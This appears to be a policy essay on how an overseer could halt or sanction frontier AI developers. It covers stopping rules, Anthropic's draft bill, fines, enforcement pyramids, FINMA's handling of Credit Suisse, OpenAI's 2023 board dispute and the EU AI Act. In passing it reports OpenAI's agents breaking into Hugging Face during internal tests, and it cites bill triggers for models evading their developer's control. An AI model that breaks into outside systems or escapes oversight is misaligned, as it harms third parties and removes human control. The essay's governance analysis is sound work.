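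One rival explanation is that supervisors were looking at the wrong things. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness argued that bank supervision had become a kind of management consulting that neglected the core risks to banks. On this view, supervisors need to redirect their attention, and tougher supervision or more rules alone would not fix the problem. The open findings give this some support. Only seven of the 31 concerned liquidity or interest rates, the two risks that brought the bank down, while 13 concerned computer systems and data. The bank had also exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, yet supervisors issued no formal finding about this risk until November 2022. But distraction does not explain why the six liquidity findings of 2021 had so little effect. Supervisors had found the problem, but they had no deadline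 after which the bank would face consequences for leaving it unsolved.

According to the review, a single failure cannot show how much each cause contributed. Still, the review and the record of prompt corrective action together suggest that an AI overseer should have several triggers, some of which should respond to early signs. For example, a developer that leaves a serious finding unresolved for 60 days could lose the right to start a larger training run until it fixes the problem. Officials could still act sooner. If they decided not to act on a warning, they would have to record their reasons for someone else to review, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose.

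### Anthropic's draft bill

The most detailed recent proposal for deciding when to stop a model comes from a developer, Anthropic. In October 2026 Politico reported that the company had shown members of Congress a draft federal bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. If they found an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

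| Matter | Answer in the draft, as reported |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An imminent and foreseeable danger that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control will do over $1 billion of damage, or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt |
| Evidence | An evaluator's assessment; no stated probability |
| Decision-maker | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
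| Voting rule | The department and the judge must both favour a halt |
| Deadline | 72 hours for the evaluator; none reported for the department or the judge |
| Burden of proof | On the government |
| Default | The model stays in use |

The harm thresholds make little sense as a stopping rule on their own, because they set a minimum for the harm, *L*, but no figure for its probability, *p*. A model with a 90% chance of causing $900 million in damage has an expected cost of $810 million, about four times the cost of a $200 million halt, but the government could not block it. A judge might also read "imminent" to mean "more likely than not", and so wait until a $50 billion harm was 50% likely, which is 125 times the stopping rule's threshold. A better clause would lower the required probability as the possible harm rises.

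The two harm thresholds are roughly consistent. American transport officials value preventing one death at about $13 million, so 50 deaths are equivalent to about $650 million. Serious injuries are valued lower, so a case with 50 serious injuries and no deaths would meet the threshold at a lower dollar value.

The 72-hour deadline is also weaker than it looks, because it starts only when the assessment ends. An evaluator who sees signs of danger in the first week of a two-month assessment could wait seven weeks and still comply. After that, the reported draft sets no time limit for the department to go to court or for the judge to rule.

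A model would be halted only if the evaluator, the department and the judge each recognised the danger in turn. If each does so for 80% of dangerous models, and their errors are independent, the procedure halts only 51% of those models. If each wrongly supports halting a safe model 10% of the time, it halts just 0.1% of safe ones. Requiring all three to agree therefore protects developers from unjustified halts but leaves the public exposed to nearly half of the dangerous models.

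Anthropic's case for such a procedure rests on the danger of giving officials too much power. Its Advanced AI Framework (2026) argues that governments need some way to block or deter dangerous models, but lists safeguards against overreach. An agency might have to go to court, might be allowed to act only on specified violations and not on its own assessment of risk, and would have to treat developers with equally capable models alike. Anthropic had recently been through a less orderly process. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that access to two of its models stopped on 12 June 2026 because of export controls and resumed on 1 July. Under the draft bill, no agency other than Commerce could suspend a model. Anthropic therefore has an obvious interest in the clause, though a single route through a court would also protect its competitors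 and make political favouritism harder.

The framework included options for speeding up the procedure. One would let the agency act provisionally against an imminent catastrophe, with its order lapsing after a set period unless a court upheld it. The order would apply while the judge deliberated, which reverses the default and resembles the stopping rule's preference for a pause that does little harm. Another would let the agency seek a ban on new releases if required reports were missing, or if the evaluator had a conflict of interest or too little time or access. An agency could prove these facts much more easily than an imminent catastrophe. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft lets Commerce act only by asking a judge, and only over the risks it lists, so it seems to omit both options.

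Critics object most to the thresholds. Mother Jones points out that the power to block would not cover a model likely to kill a few people, or harms such as AI-powered fraud. It also objects to concentrating authority in one agency of an industry-friendly government while overriding stronger state laws. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the bill would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Anthropic's framework accepts such preemption only if the federal regime is at least as strong as the strongest measures the framework proposes. If the draft bill leaves out the provisional orders, it seems unlikely to pass that test.

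Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents developers have disclosed did damage on the scale of the thresholds. The power could still have applied, because the draft concerns what a model might do. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Commerce could have argued that the same agents might soon cause far greater damage. But it would have had to persuade a judge that that damage was imminent, even though OpenAI's own engineers had taken two months to understand what they had seen.

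American proposals usually set high thresholds for catastrophic risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the American bills it reviewed defined it as more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage, while the European Union also counts disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm. CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives.

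The U.S. House's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a lower threshold for reporting than for government action. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, says that developers would have to report such incidents within 72 hours, but the government could act only on large events. The low threshold for reports is sensible because filing one takes little effort. But the bill gives an overseer few options between receiving a report and proving a catastrophe, which is where most of its cases would fall.

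### Time to build and time to check

Developers may build new models faster than an overseer can reach decisions about the old ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish two numbers for each new generation of models. "Time to build" is the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release. "Time to check" is how long an independent team with full access takes to finish a review. The team must define the review before starting, because otherwise it could declare the work complete whenever the deadline arrived.

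Neither number measures safety. The length of a review doesn't determine its quality, and checking a system need not be faster than building it. The proposal is mainly about "review debt", Rosenbacke and colleagues' term for the unresolved questions about one generation that a developer carries into the next. They want each developer to publish a rule that lists what reviewers must complete before the next major step can begin.

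Suppose a developer finishes a new model every three months, and one team needs four months to check each model. If the team checks them in order, a backlog builds up, and each model waits a month longer than the one before it for its check to begin.

| End of year | Models built | Models checked | Models not fully checked | Wait before the newest model's review starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 months |
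| 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 7 months |
| 3 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 11 months |
| 4 | 16 | 11 | 5 | 15 months |

Each model waits a month longer than the one before it. By the end of the fourth year, the newest model will wait 15 months for its review to start, and the developer will have built five more by then. The team could end the wait by skipping old models and always reviewing the newest, but about a quarter of the models would then never be reviewed, including some that people still use.

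Delays occur even when an overseer's staff can keep up on average, because work arrives irregularly. Suppose incident reports arrive at random at an average rate of λ a week, staff can handle an average of μ a week, and some reports take much longer than others. In the standard model of such a queue, the average number of unfinished reports is λ/(μ − λ). Staff who can handle 10 reports a week will have an average of 4 unfinished if 8 arrive each week, 9 if 9 arrive, and 19 if 9.5 arrive. An overseer with no spare capacity may look efficient to its funders, but a small increase in incidents would create a large backlog.

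An overseer can shorten the queue by hiring more reviewers, automating part of the review, or making the developer wait. In the example, a rule that each new model must wait for the previous review would slow the developer from four models a year to three, and the backlog would never exceed one. The developer would then have a strong reason to help reviewers work faster, just as undercapitalised banks have a reason to submit their plans quickly. It would also have a reason to press for shallow reviews, so an independent body has to decide what counts as a complete review.

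Developers can manipulate the clocks too, for instance by starting the building clock late. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a supervisor keep both clocks, record each stage of development separately and audit a sample of decisions. Until such a supervisor exists, the developer would keep the clocks and publish its definitions.

A developer could publish the numbers now with little disadvantage, but a binding rule to wait would put it behind any competitor that did not. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore suggest that the rule take effect only once a set number of developers have signed, as with many treaties. Because there are so few frontier developers, that number may have to be nearly all of them, and one company's refusal to sign could keep the rule from ever taking effect.

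## What makes a decision enforceable

A developer can break an agreement it has signed or ignore an order it receives. Whether it does will depend largely on how much it stands to lose by disobeying. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) gave economists their standard model of this choice, in which people break a rule when they expect to gain more than the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it.

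### What a fine can deter

Consider a hypothetical developer with a yearly turnover of $50 billion, under a law that caps fines at 3% of turnover, as the EU AI Act does for general-purpose models. The largest possible fine is $1.5 billion. If the developer sees a 25% chance that the overseer will impose it, the expected fine is

0.03 × $50 billion × 0.25 = $375 million

The expected fine is $375 million, which is less than three days' revenue for this developer, at about $137 million a day. A breach that earns more than the expected fine is therefore profitable on average.

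The 25% combines several uncertain steps. For example, an overseer that notices half of all breaches and can defend half of its fines in court has a 25% chance of successfully fining any given breach. Appeals also delay payment. If the developer can earn 10% a year on its money and pays after four years, the expected fine costs it only $256 million in today's money. To deter a breach worth $2 billion at the same 25% chance, the fine would have to be $8 billion, or 16% of turnover. Better inspections alone would not be enough, because a $1.5 billion fine is smaller than the gain even if the developer is certain to pay it. The AI Now Institute similarly argues that many technology companies in America have grown so large that penalties are little more than a routine expense.

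Some regulators can only take back the profit from a breach, which deters even less. If the overseer recovers a gain *g* with probability *p*, the company still keeps (1 − *p*)*g* on average, so breaking the rule is profitable unless the overseer always succeeds. Reckless conduct may also end in a loss, which leaves nothing to take back. *Fines, accountability regime and enforcement transparency* (Amstad, 2026), by the chair of the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, gives the example of Credit Suisse, which lost about $5 billion when the investment firm Archegos collapsed. FINMA had no profit to confiscate, while American authorities fined the bank $268.5 million and British authorities fined it £87 million.

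Fines work best against breaches that a company repeats and can correct. If filing an incident report late saves a developer $100,000 and the overseer fines one late report in four, any fine above $400,000 makes lateness unprofitable on average. A developer that files 20 reports late has a 99.7% chance of being fined at least once, and the overseer can raise the fine if reports keep arriving late.

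After an irreversible disaster, it is too late for the overseer to adjust the fine. If a developer has a 25% chance of being sanctioned for a $50 billion harm, the fine would have to be $200 billion, four times the developer's turnover, to make it take full account of that harm. The company would go bankrupt long before paying that. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives this inability to pay as one of the main reasons to regulate dangerous activities in advance instead of relying on payments afterwards.

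### Powers that work before the harm

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the best-known power of this kind. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected within 60 days. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide. She kept finding the company's evidence incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, until doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress reversed the default, so a new drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it.

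The AI Now Institute calls this control over market entry the FDA's "big stick". A fine has to outweigh profit the company has already made, whereas a company waiting for approval loses potential profit every week it withholds data. The FDA can also ban people who break the law from working in the industry, and it can have border officials detain suspect imports.

AI has no equivalent single point of entry. The AI Now Institute describes the existing American entry requirements as haphazard, since cloud services that hold federal data need security certification but the rest of the industry does not. A law would also have to define which companies need approval, because a broad definition of an AI company could include a retailer like Walmart that builds systems for its own use.

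Checking a model only at release would be too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, before any release decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore let an outside supervisor halt three kinds of action: starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting agents operate outside an isolated test environment. With so short a list, a developer can know in advance when it might have to stop.

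Licence conditions give the overseer options between full approval and refusal. It could allow a model but limit the number of users, or keep the model's agents off the internet until further tests are complete. It could loosen or tighten these conditions as evidence arrives. The overseer still needs the power to stop a model if faults appear after release. But once a developer has published a model's weights, a stop order can't recall the copies, so the overseer's last effective decision on an open model comes before release.

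Vague powers are risky under American law. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authority from Congress to settle questions of great economic and political importance. If a law told an overseer only to "ensure safety", a developer could argue in court that Congress never gave the overseer the power to halt a model, and might well win. The AI Now Institute recommends that any law creating an AI regulator state its powers expressly.

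### The enforcement pyramid

An overseer that can only shut a developer down will seldom do so, and developers will know it. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving regulators a series of increasingly severe sanctions instead. Regulators should begin with the mildest, move up when a company resists, and move back down when it cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite drew the sanctions as a pyramid because most cases should be resolved with the milder ones near the bottom.

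| Step | Sanction in the pyramid | Possible equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Persuasion | Talks about a fault and how to repair it |
| 2 | Warning letter | Written finding with a deadline |
| 3 | Civil penalty | Fine for each day the fault remains |
| 4 | Criminal penalty | Prosecution of the company or responsible managers |
| 5 | Licence suspension | Temporary halt to a release or training run |
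| 6 | Licence revocation | Loss of permission to train or sell frontier models |

The regulator begins with persuasion because it can't tell in advance which companies mean well. Punishing a well-meaning company is expensive and may turn it into an opponent. A company that ignores reasonable requests shows that persuasion won't be enough, and gives the regulator a public justification for stronger measures.

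Warnings and fines work better when a developer expects harsher sanctions to follow. Suppose that a developer would save $10 million by refusing to repair a fault. A warning costs it nothing, a fine costs $5 million and a suspended licence costs $100 million. If the developer expects a 50% chance of a fine for ignoring the warning, and then a 50% chance of suspension if it still refuses, its expected cost of refusing throughout is 0.5 × (5 + 0.5 × 100), or $27.5 million. This is more than it would save, so it will repair the fault. If it believes that the overseer would never suspend a licence, the expected cost falls to $2.5 million and it will ignore the warning.

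The developer could also wait until it is fined before complying, so each step of escalation allows some delay. That delay is acceptable for late paperwork but dangerous when an agent is already attacking other people's systems. An overseer therefore needs permission to start with one of its strongest measures when the harm could be fast or irreversible.

Researchers have tested responsive regulation less often than its influence would suggest. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) distinguished a "tit for tat" version, in which the regulator answers each act of cooperation or resistance in kind, from a "restorative justice" version, in which it tries to build respect and agreement about repairing the harm. Using surveys of Australian companies about the competition regulator, they found that it rarely used tit for tat and that the effects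 were modest when it did. The strategy might work better if regulators followed it consistently, but the study leaves that question open.

Other evidence is mixed on whether regulators should start gently. *Enhanced enforcement outcomes through a responsive regulation approach to sales tax enforcement* (2017) examined American-style targeted enforcement in which officials first engaged with businesses that evaded sales tax and held back harsher measures from those that cooperated. It reports better results, but not from a randomised experiment. When the US Environmental Protection Agency tried different messages on contractors who had to certify that they followed lead-paint rules, threatening messages raised compliance more than friendly ones, although the agency did no extra enforcement. This suggests that a regulator should mention its harsher measures early, even while it is still only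 asking for compliance.

Two further conditions matter for an AI overseer with new staff. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) hypothesizes that escalation succeeds only if the regulator can persuade people that the law is morally right. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020) reviews the evidence and warns that officials without guidance or training may enforce rules inconsistently or favour some companies. With so few frontier developers, any difference in treatment would be easy to notice and to blame on politics. The overseer could reduce this risk by publishing in advance what would normally lead it to escalate a case.

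### FINMA and Credit Suisse

FINMA's own figures resemble the pyramid. According to Amstad, FINMA opens about 750 investigations a year into possible breaches, and in over 90% of them the institution complies fully within three months on average. At Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, the lower steps failed for years. The bank came close to insolvency in March 2023, and the authorities arranged a takeover by its rival UBS over a weekend.

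The regulator had acted against the bank repeatedly. FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) lists nine reprimands, 16 criminal charges, and 11 completed enforcement proceedings against the bank since 2012. Between 2018 and 2022, FINMA's staff inspected the bank 108 times and recorded 382 points that required action, 113 of them high-risk or critical. FINMA also demanded extra capital, intervened in the bank's governance, and restricted some of its business. In summer 2022, it told the bank to prepare for a crisis, including by planning to sell parts of itself. In a statement on the report, FINMA (2023) concluded that it had exhausted its legal powers.

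The Parliamentary Investigation Committee was less sure in *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024). It agreed that FINMA had made ample use of inspections, stress tests and yearly assessment letters. But FINMA had to repeat some requests for several years, and it "very rarely issued formal rulings", which are easier to enforce than letters. FINMA kept returning to the second step of the pyramid.

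FINMA had also weakened one of its own triggers. In 2017 it gave the bank's parent company a "regulatory filter", which let the company ignore a change in accounting rules when calculating its capital. FINMA expected the filter to add about 8 billion Swiss francs to reported capital, but by the end of 2019 it was adding 15.3 billion. Without it, the parent's capital ratio would have fallen to 5% by the third quarter of 2022, well below the legal minimum, and FINMA would have had to demand more capital earlier. The committee considered the filter lawful but inappropriate.

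Politics made escalation harder. The committee found that the government made concessions to the large banks despite objections from FINMA and the central bank, and that political pressure on FINMA grew. FINMA's chair resigned at the end of 2020, halfway through a term, after his relations with the finance minister deteriorated. A regulator in that position may hesitate to publicly confront a bank the government wants to keep competitive.

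FINMA did lack several powers that its foreign counterparts had. It asked for them after the collapse and repeated the request when the inquiry reported (FINMA 2024). In August 2026 the Swiss government proposed to grant these powers. The table draws on the Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026), on Amstad, and on Mondaq's *Federal Council Launches Consultation On Amendments To Banking Act And Liquidity Ordinance* (2026).

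| What FINMA lacked | Position at the time | Proposal of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | FINMA could only confiscate profits from a breach | Up to 10% of average annual operating income over three years |
| Pressure to act on time | FINMA could not charge for delay | Repeated penalty payments until the bank carries out an order |
| Named responsibility | FINMA had to prove a direct link between a manager and a breach | Banks with 250 or more employees must record who is responsible for which decisions |
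| Publicity | FINMA published about 7% of concluded enforcement cases | Publication as a general rule |
| Early intervention | FINMA usually needed a breach or a risk of insolvency | Action as soon as risks are apparent |

The consultation on these proposals ended on 19 November, and they could take effect in early 2029 at the earliest, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government wants to rein in bank executives*. Swissinfo describes the cap on fines as a share of operating profit, whereas Mondaq refers to operating income. The difference matters because a bank that makes a loss has no profit from which to calculate a fine. According to Family Wealth Report, Swiss banks object that FINMA would become a "super-authority" able to interfere in normal business. A related objection is that one authority should not both investigate and punish. Amstad replies that two levels of courts could review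 every fine.

Nobody knows whether these powers would have saved Credit Suisse. Between 2012 and 2022 the bank paid over 11 billion francs in fines, settlements and damages, mostly abroad, and paid its staff 31.7 billion in variable pay. Shareholders bore the penalties, while managers kept most of their rewards. Amstad argues that a bank takes a fine more seriously when it comes from the authority that can also withdraw its licence. This is plausible, but American and British regulators could also restrict Credit Suisse's business in their countries, and their fines did not change its conduct enough.

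Repeated penalty payments and named responsibility seem more promising because they address the two problems that persisted for years, delay and having no one to hold accountable. Suppose a developer gains $20 million for each day it delays a repair. A single $300 million fine stops being a deterrent after 15 days, whereas a penalty of $30 million a day makes every further day a loss. Named responsibility also has limits, because FINMA would still have to prove that a manager was at fault, though a written list of duties would make this easier.

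FINMA has an interest in blaming its lack of powers, and both the filter and how few formal rulings it issued were within its control. But the Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024) attributed the crisis to years of mismanagement at the bank and did not find that misconduct by the authorities had caused it, so even a regulator with better powers might have failed to turn the bank around.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

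Unlike FINMA, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had a simple and severe sanction that they could use at once. The nonprofit controlled the company that made ChatGPT, so they could dismiss its chief executive without asking investors. The investors' agreement with the company advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the board. Five days later he had his job back, and three of those four directors were leaving the board.

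The employees had the most leverage over the board because OpenAI's value depended on them and they could leave. More than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to quit unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Many admired him, but they also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Nobody can say with confidence how much each motive mattered.

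The employees' threat to leave was much stronger because Microsoft could hire almost all of them and continue their work. It offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, supplied its computers, and had rights to use much of its technology, yet it learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes before the public did.

The board also gave employees and investors no specific examples of what Altman had concealed, so they had little reason to accept the disruption. In 2024, after the directors had lost the dispute, a former director, Helen Toner, said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. A law firm hired by the company reported in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but had not given important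 stakeholders notice, made a full inquiry or let Altman respond. OpenAI has published only a summary of the report, which says the firm also found that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board had formal authority, while the employees and Microsoft had real authority. The board also went straight to a sanction near the top of the pyramid, with no visible warning that might have prepared others to support it. FINMA, by contrast, gave warnings for years but didn't convince the bank that it would take the final step. An overseer must be willing to act when its requests fail, and it needs a record of those requests to show the people whose cooperation it will need.

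Other stop orders might not meet the same resistance as in this episode. Employees who threatened to leave over a popular chief executive's removal might accept a two-week pause on a training run, particularly if they had seen the evidence and kept their jobs. A government, unlike a private board, can also order Microsoft or another company not to continue the halted work.

### Stopping a developer that the state needs

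A government that relies on a developer for defence, tax collection or hospitals will hesitate to shut down its models. The stopping rule from the previous section can include this. If *D* is the cost to public services of losing the model, the government should halt it only when

*pL* > *C* + *D*, which means *p* > (*C* + *D*)/*L*

With a possible harm of $50 billion and an ordinary cost of $200 million, the threshold for halting a model is a 0.4% chance of disaster. If halting it would also cause $5 billion of disruption to public services, the threshold rises to 10.4%. A model with a 5% chance of causing the disaster would then keep running, even though the expected harm is $2.5 billion. If the government had a replacement ready that cut the disruption to $300 million, the threshold would fall to 1% and the same model would have to stop.

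Agencies can reduce *D* long before a crisis by buying from more than one developer and practising the switch between them. Swiss banking shows why practice matters. FINMA had approved Credit Suisse's recovery plans in 2022, but some of the measures could not be carried out as planned during the crisis. The authorities had prepared to restructure the bank but chose a takeover as the faster and less risky way to stabilise it. The takeover required a second large Swiss bank able to buy Credit Suisse, and Switzerland now has only one bank of that size.

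An overseer can also choose an order that does less harm to the state. Hospitals may suffer badly if a developer must switch off the model they use, but they lose nothing today if it must stop training its next one. If the danger comes from agents with internet access, the overseer could remove that access and leave the rest of the service running. Sanctions against responsible managers, such as the FDA's bans on individuals, also leave the service in place.

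Some models will be dangerous enough to stop despite the disruption, so the mandate has to settle who can grant an exception. If any minister can quietly tell the overseer to wait, the developer will lobby ministers instead of fixing the fault. A better rule would let a halt take effect unless a named official exempts a particular use in writing, for a fixed period, and reports the exemption to the legislature. An exempted hospital or military unit could then keep using the model while the developer's other customers switched to something else.

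The order will also be easier to enforce if it binds companies other than the developer. Cloud providers can cut off computing power, and large customers can refuse an unapproved model. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June showed that the US government can act quickly against a major developer when it wants to. They did not show whether it would do so against a developer its own agencies depend on, and its willingness may change as those agencies use AI for more of their work.

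Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a stop authority nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". An overseer could hold a yearly exercise in which it orders a developer to suspend one service for an hour while independent observers measure how long this takes and what breaks. Such a test would do far less harm than discovering during an emergency that nobody has the password or that a public agency has no substitute for the service. It would also give the developer's staff and customers some experience of obeying a stop order before they faced a longer one.

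### Contracts, and a trust inside the company

An overseer without a statute can get some of these powers by contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a contract as the middle stage between voluntary publication and law. They point to the New York Clearing House, an association of banks that examined its members when rumours spread, long before the United States had a central bank. It published the results and could suspend or expel a member. Banks valued membership, so expulsion was a serious threat. Later statutes took over much of the association's role.

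The agreements that admit embedded evaluators could similarly give them the right to stop specified actions. The remedy is difficult because a court normally awards compensation for a broken contract, and an evaluator whom a developer ignores has lost very little money, even if the public faces a large risk. The contract should therefore let the evaluator seek an immediate court order, or require the developer to pay an agreed sum. American courts may refuse to enforce a sum far above the loss the parties could reasonably expect, so the drafters can't rely on a $10 billion penalty.

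Customers may have more leverage than evaluators. Suppose a government buys $2 billion of services a year from a developer and can end the contract if the developer ignores a stop order. If the developer expects an 80% chance that the government would leave, defiance costs it $1.6 billion in expected sales in the first year, over four times the expected fine of $375 million. The threat fails if the government has no other supplier, which is another reason to keep one.

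A contract also lasts only as long as the parties want it to. The developer can decline to renew it, or agree to triggers so narrow that they never apply. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that the developer can also negotiate exceptions until the exceptions cover the parts that matter. An agreement would be harder to weaken if it bound several developers for a long term and an outside party could enforce it, but developers have little reason to sign one like that unless they expect a stricter law otherwise.

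Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company described publicly in 2023, gives outsiders some control over the company. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a growing share of its directors, rising to a majority. Those directors could dismiss a chief executive who ignored a serious danger. But the trustees cannot themselves order the company to halt a model, and the directors they elect would still depend on staff and investors, as OpenAI's did. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

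## How gaps in a mandate are filled, and who checks the overseer

Trusts, contracts and statutes all leave details open, and somebody has to settle them after the founders have signed. Founders can decide who will settle them and how long that person or body may take. They also have to decide who can correct the overseer, because a body that fills gaps in its own mandate may claim powers that nobody meant to give it.

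### Six ways to complete a mandate

| Route | Who writes the detail | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The body's own rules | The overseer and its advisers | The kilogram thresholds in nuclear safeguards | The overseer may enlarge its own powers |
| Industry code | Companies, sometimes with officials | FINRA's rules for securities firms | Companies may write rules that suit them |
| Technical standard | Committees of standards bodies | European standards for high-risk AI systems | Slow, and few outsiders can afford to take part |
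| Contract | The developer and its partners | Terms for embedded evaluators | Binds only those who sign |
| Court ruling | Judges | *Loper Bright* on the powers of agencies | Comes only after a dispute |
| Reform after a crisis | The legislature | The Sarbanes-Oxley Act after Enron | Comes after the harm |

The best way to fill a gap in a mandate depends on what was left open. The overseer should write test methods itself, so that it can revise them often, but legislators should settle in the statute who appoints an auditor, because that choice determines who has power over whom. Standards committees have technical experts but work slowly. The European Commission asked two of them for AI standards by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. After a crisis, legislators can pass reforms that were blocked before, but they tend to write rules for the accident they have just seen.

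### The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, combines several of these routes. It makes the European Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The Commission's AI Office does the daily work. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

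The Act itself sets the Commission's main powers. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, request access to the source code and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Under Article 93, it can tell a developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

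Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies if a developer refuses to provide documents or model access, so it can't lower its maximum fine by hiding a breach. But nothing in these articles expressly lets the Commission stop a training run.

Much of the rest was open when the Act passed.

| What the Act left open | Who settles it | The answer |
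|---|---|---|
| How soon "without undue delay" is for reporting a serious incident | Code of Practice | From two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| How to assess and reduce systemic risk | Code of Practice | A written safety framework, a report on each model and, with exceptions, outside evaluators |
| Which models are general-purpose | Commission guidelines | An indicative threshold of 10²³ training operations |
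| When someone who modifies a model takes on its developer's duties | Commission guidelines | When the modification uses more than a third of the original computing power |
| How to choose outside experts and conduct proceedings for a fine | Commission implementing acts | Detailed procedural rules |

Thirteen independent experts chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice, and about 1,000 people from companies, universities, governments and civil society took part. Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, and the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that this gave the companies privileged access. The Code appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late but three weeks before the developers' duties began.

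The drafters had a reason to finish, because the Commission could have imposed common rules if the Code had not been ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office had found it inadequate. Developers don't have to sign the Code, but those that refuse must show in another way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A developer that refuses to sign the Code therefore still has legal duties under the Act, whereas one that leaves the White House Accord has no duties under the Accord.

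The Commission's numbers are easy to apply but can miss dangerous changes. For example, removing a model's safeguards may take far less than a third of the computing power that went into training it. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) discuss the related question of when a change to a high-risk system should require a new assessment. They argue that removing safety features should, but ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) should not.

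The 10²⁵ threshold will also become outdated as smaller models become more capable. If the computing power needed to train a model with a given ability halves every year, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take an eighth of that in three years. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which lets it adjust non-essential parts of a law unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. It can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, including after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

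Developers can contest that classification. Novelli and colleagues consider this an important check on the Commission but expect rich companies to use it to cause delays. A similar dispute suggests that delay may not help them much. The retailer Zalando sued in June 2023 over its classification as a very large platform under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. The Commission's decision stayed in force during the case, which Zalando lost in September 2025.

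The powers in Articles 91 to 93 and the fines have applied only since 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. By late November the Commission had held these powers for less than four months, too short to judge how well they work. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission issued its first fine, €120 million against the platform X, in December 2025, almost two years after opening proceedings.

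### Procedures that steer an agency

Legislators who leave details to an agency risk getting a policy they didn't agree to. In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast explain why legislators may be unable to reverse the policy later.

Suppose AI policies run from 0 (no oversight) to 100 (government approval for every release). The House of Representatives prefers 40, the Senate 50 and the president 70, and they agree on a law at 55. If the new agency moves its policy to 70, the House and Senate will want to move it back, but the president will veto their bill. If the agency moves to 40, the House will block any correction. Unless Congress can override a veto, the agency can choose any policy between 40 and 70 without being reversed.

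McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argue that founders can prevent much of this drift through procedure. If an agency has to announce a proposed rule, invite comments and explain its decision, the founders hear about the rule before it takes effect and gains supporters. Founders can also choose whom the agency must consult and who has to prove what. These choices favour some groups long after the founders have left office. An AI overseer that consults only developers will learn mostly about the costs of its rules. If its mandate also funds independent researchers to test draft rules, it will hear more about gaps in those rules.

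The theory is better at explaining why founders might write such procedures than at predicting who will benefit from them. Steven Balla's *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1998) examined comments on a reform of payments to American doctors and found that the agency did not respond more favourably to the doctors Congress had meant to help.

### Opponents who help design the agency

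Terry Moe's *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) is more pessimistic. Opponents who can't block a new agency often have enough votes to demand a compromise, and they try to make the agency weak, for example by dividing its powers, adding slow procedures or giving companies many chances to object. Its supporters may also burden it with rigid rules, because they fear that the next government will use any discretion against them.

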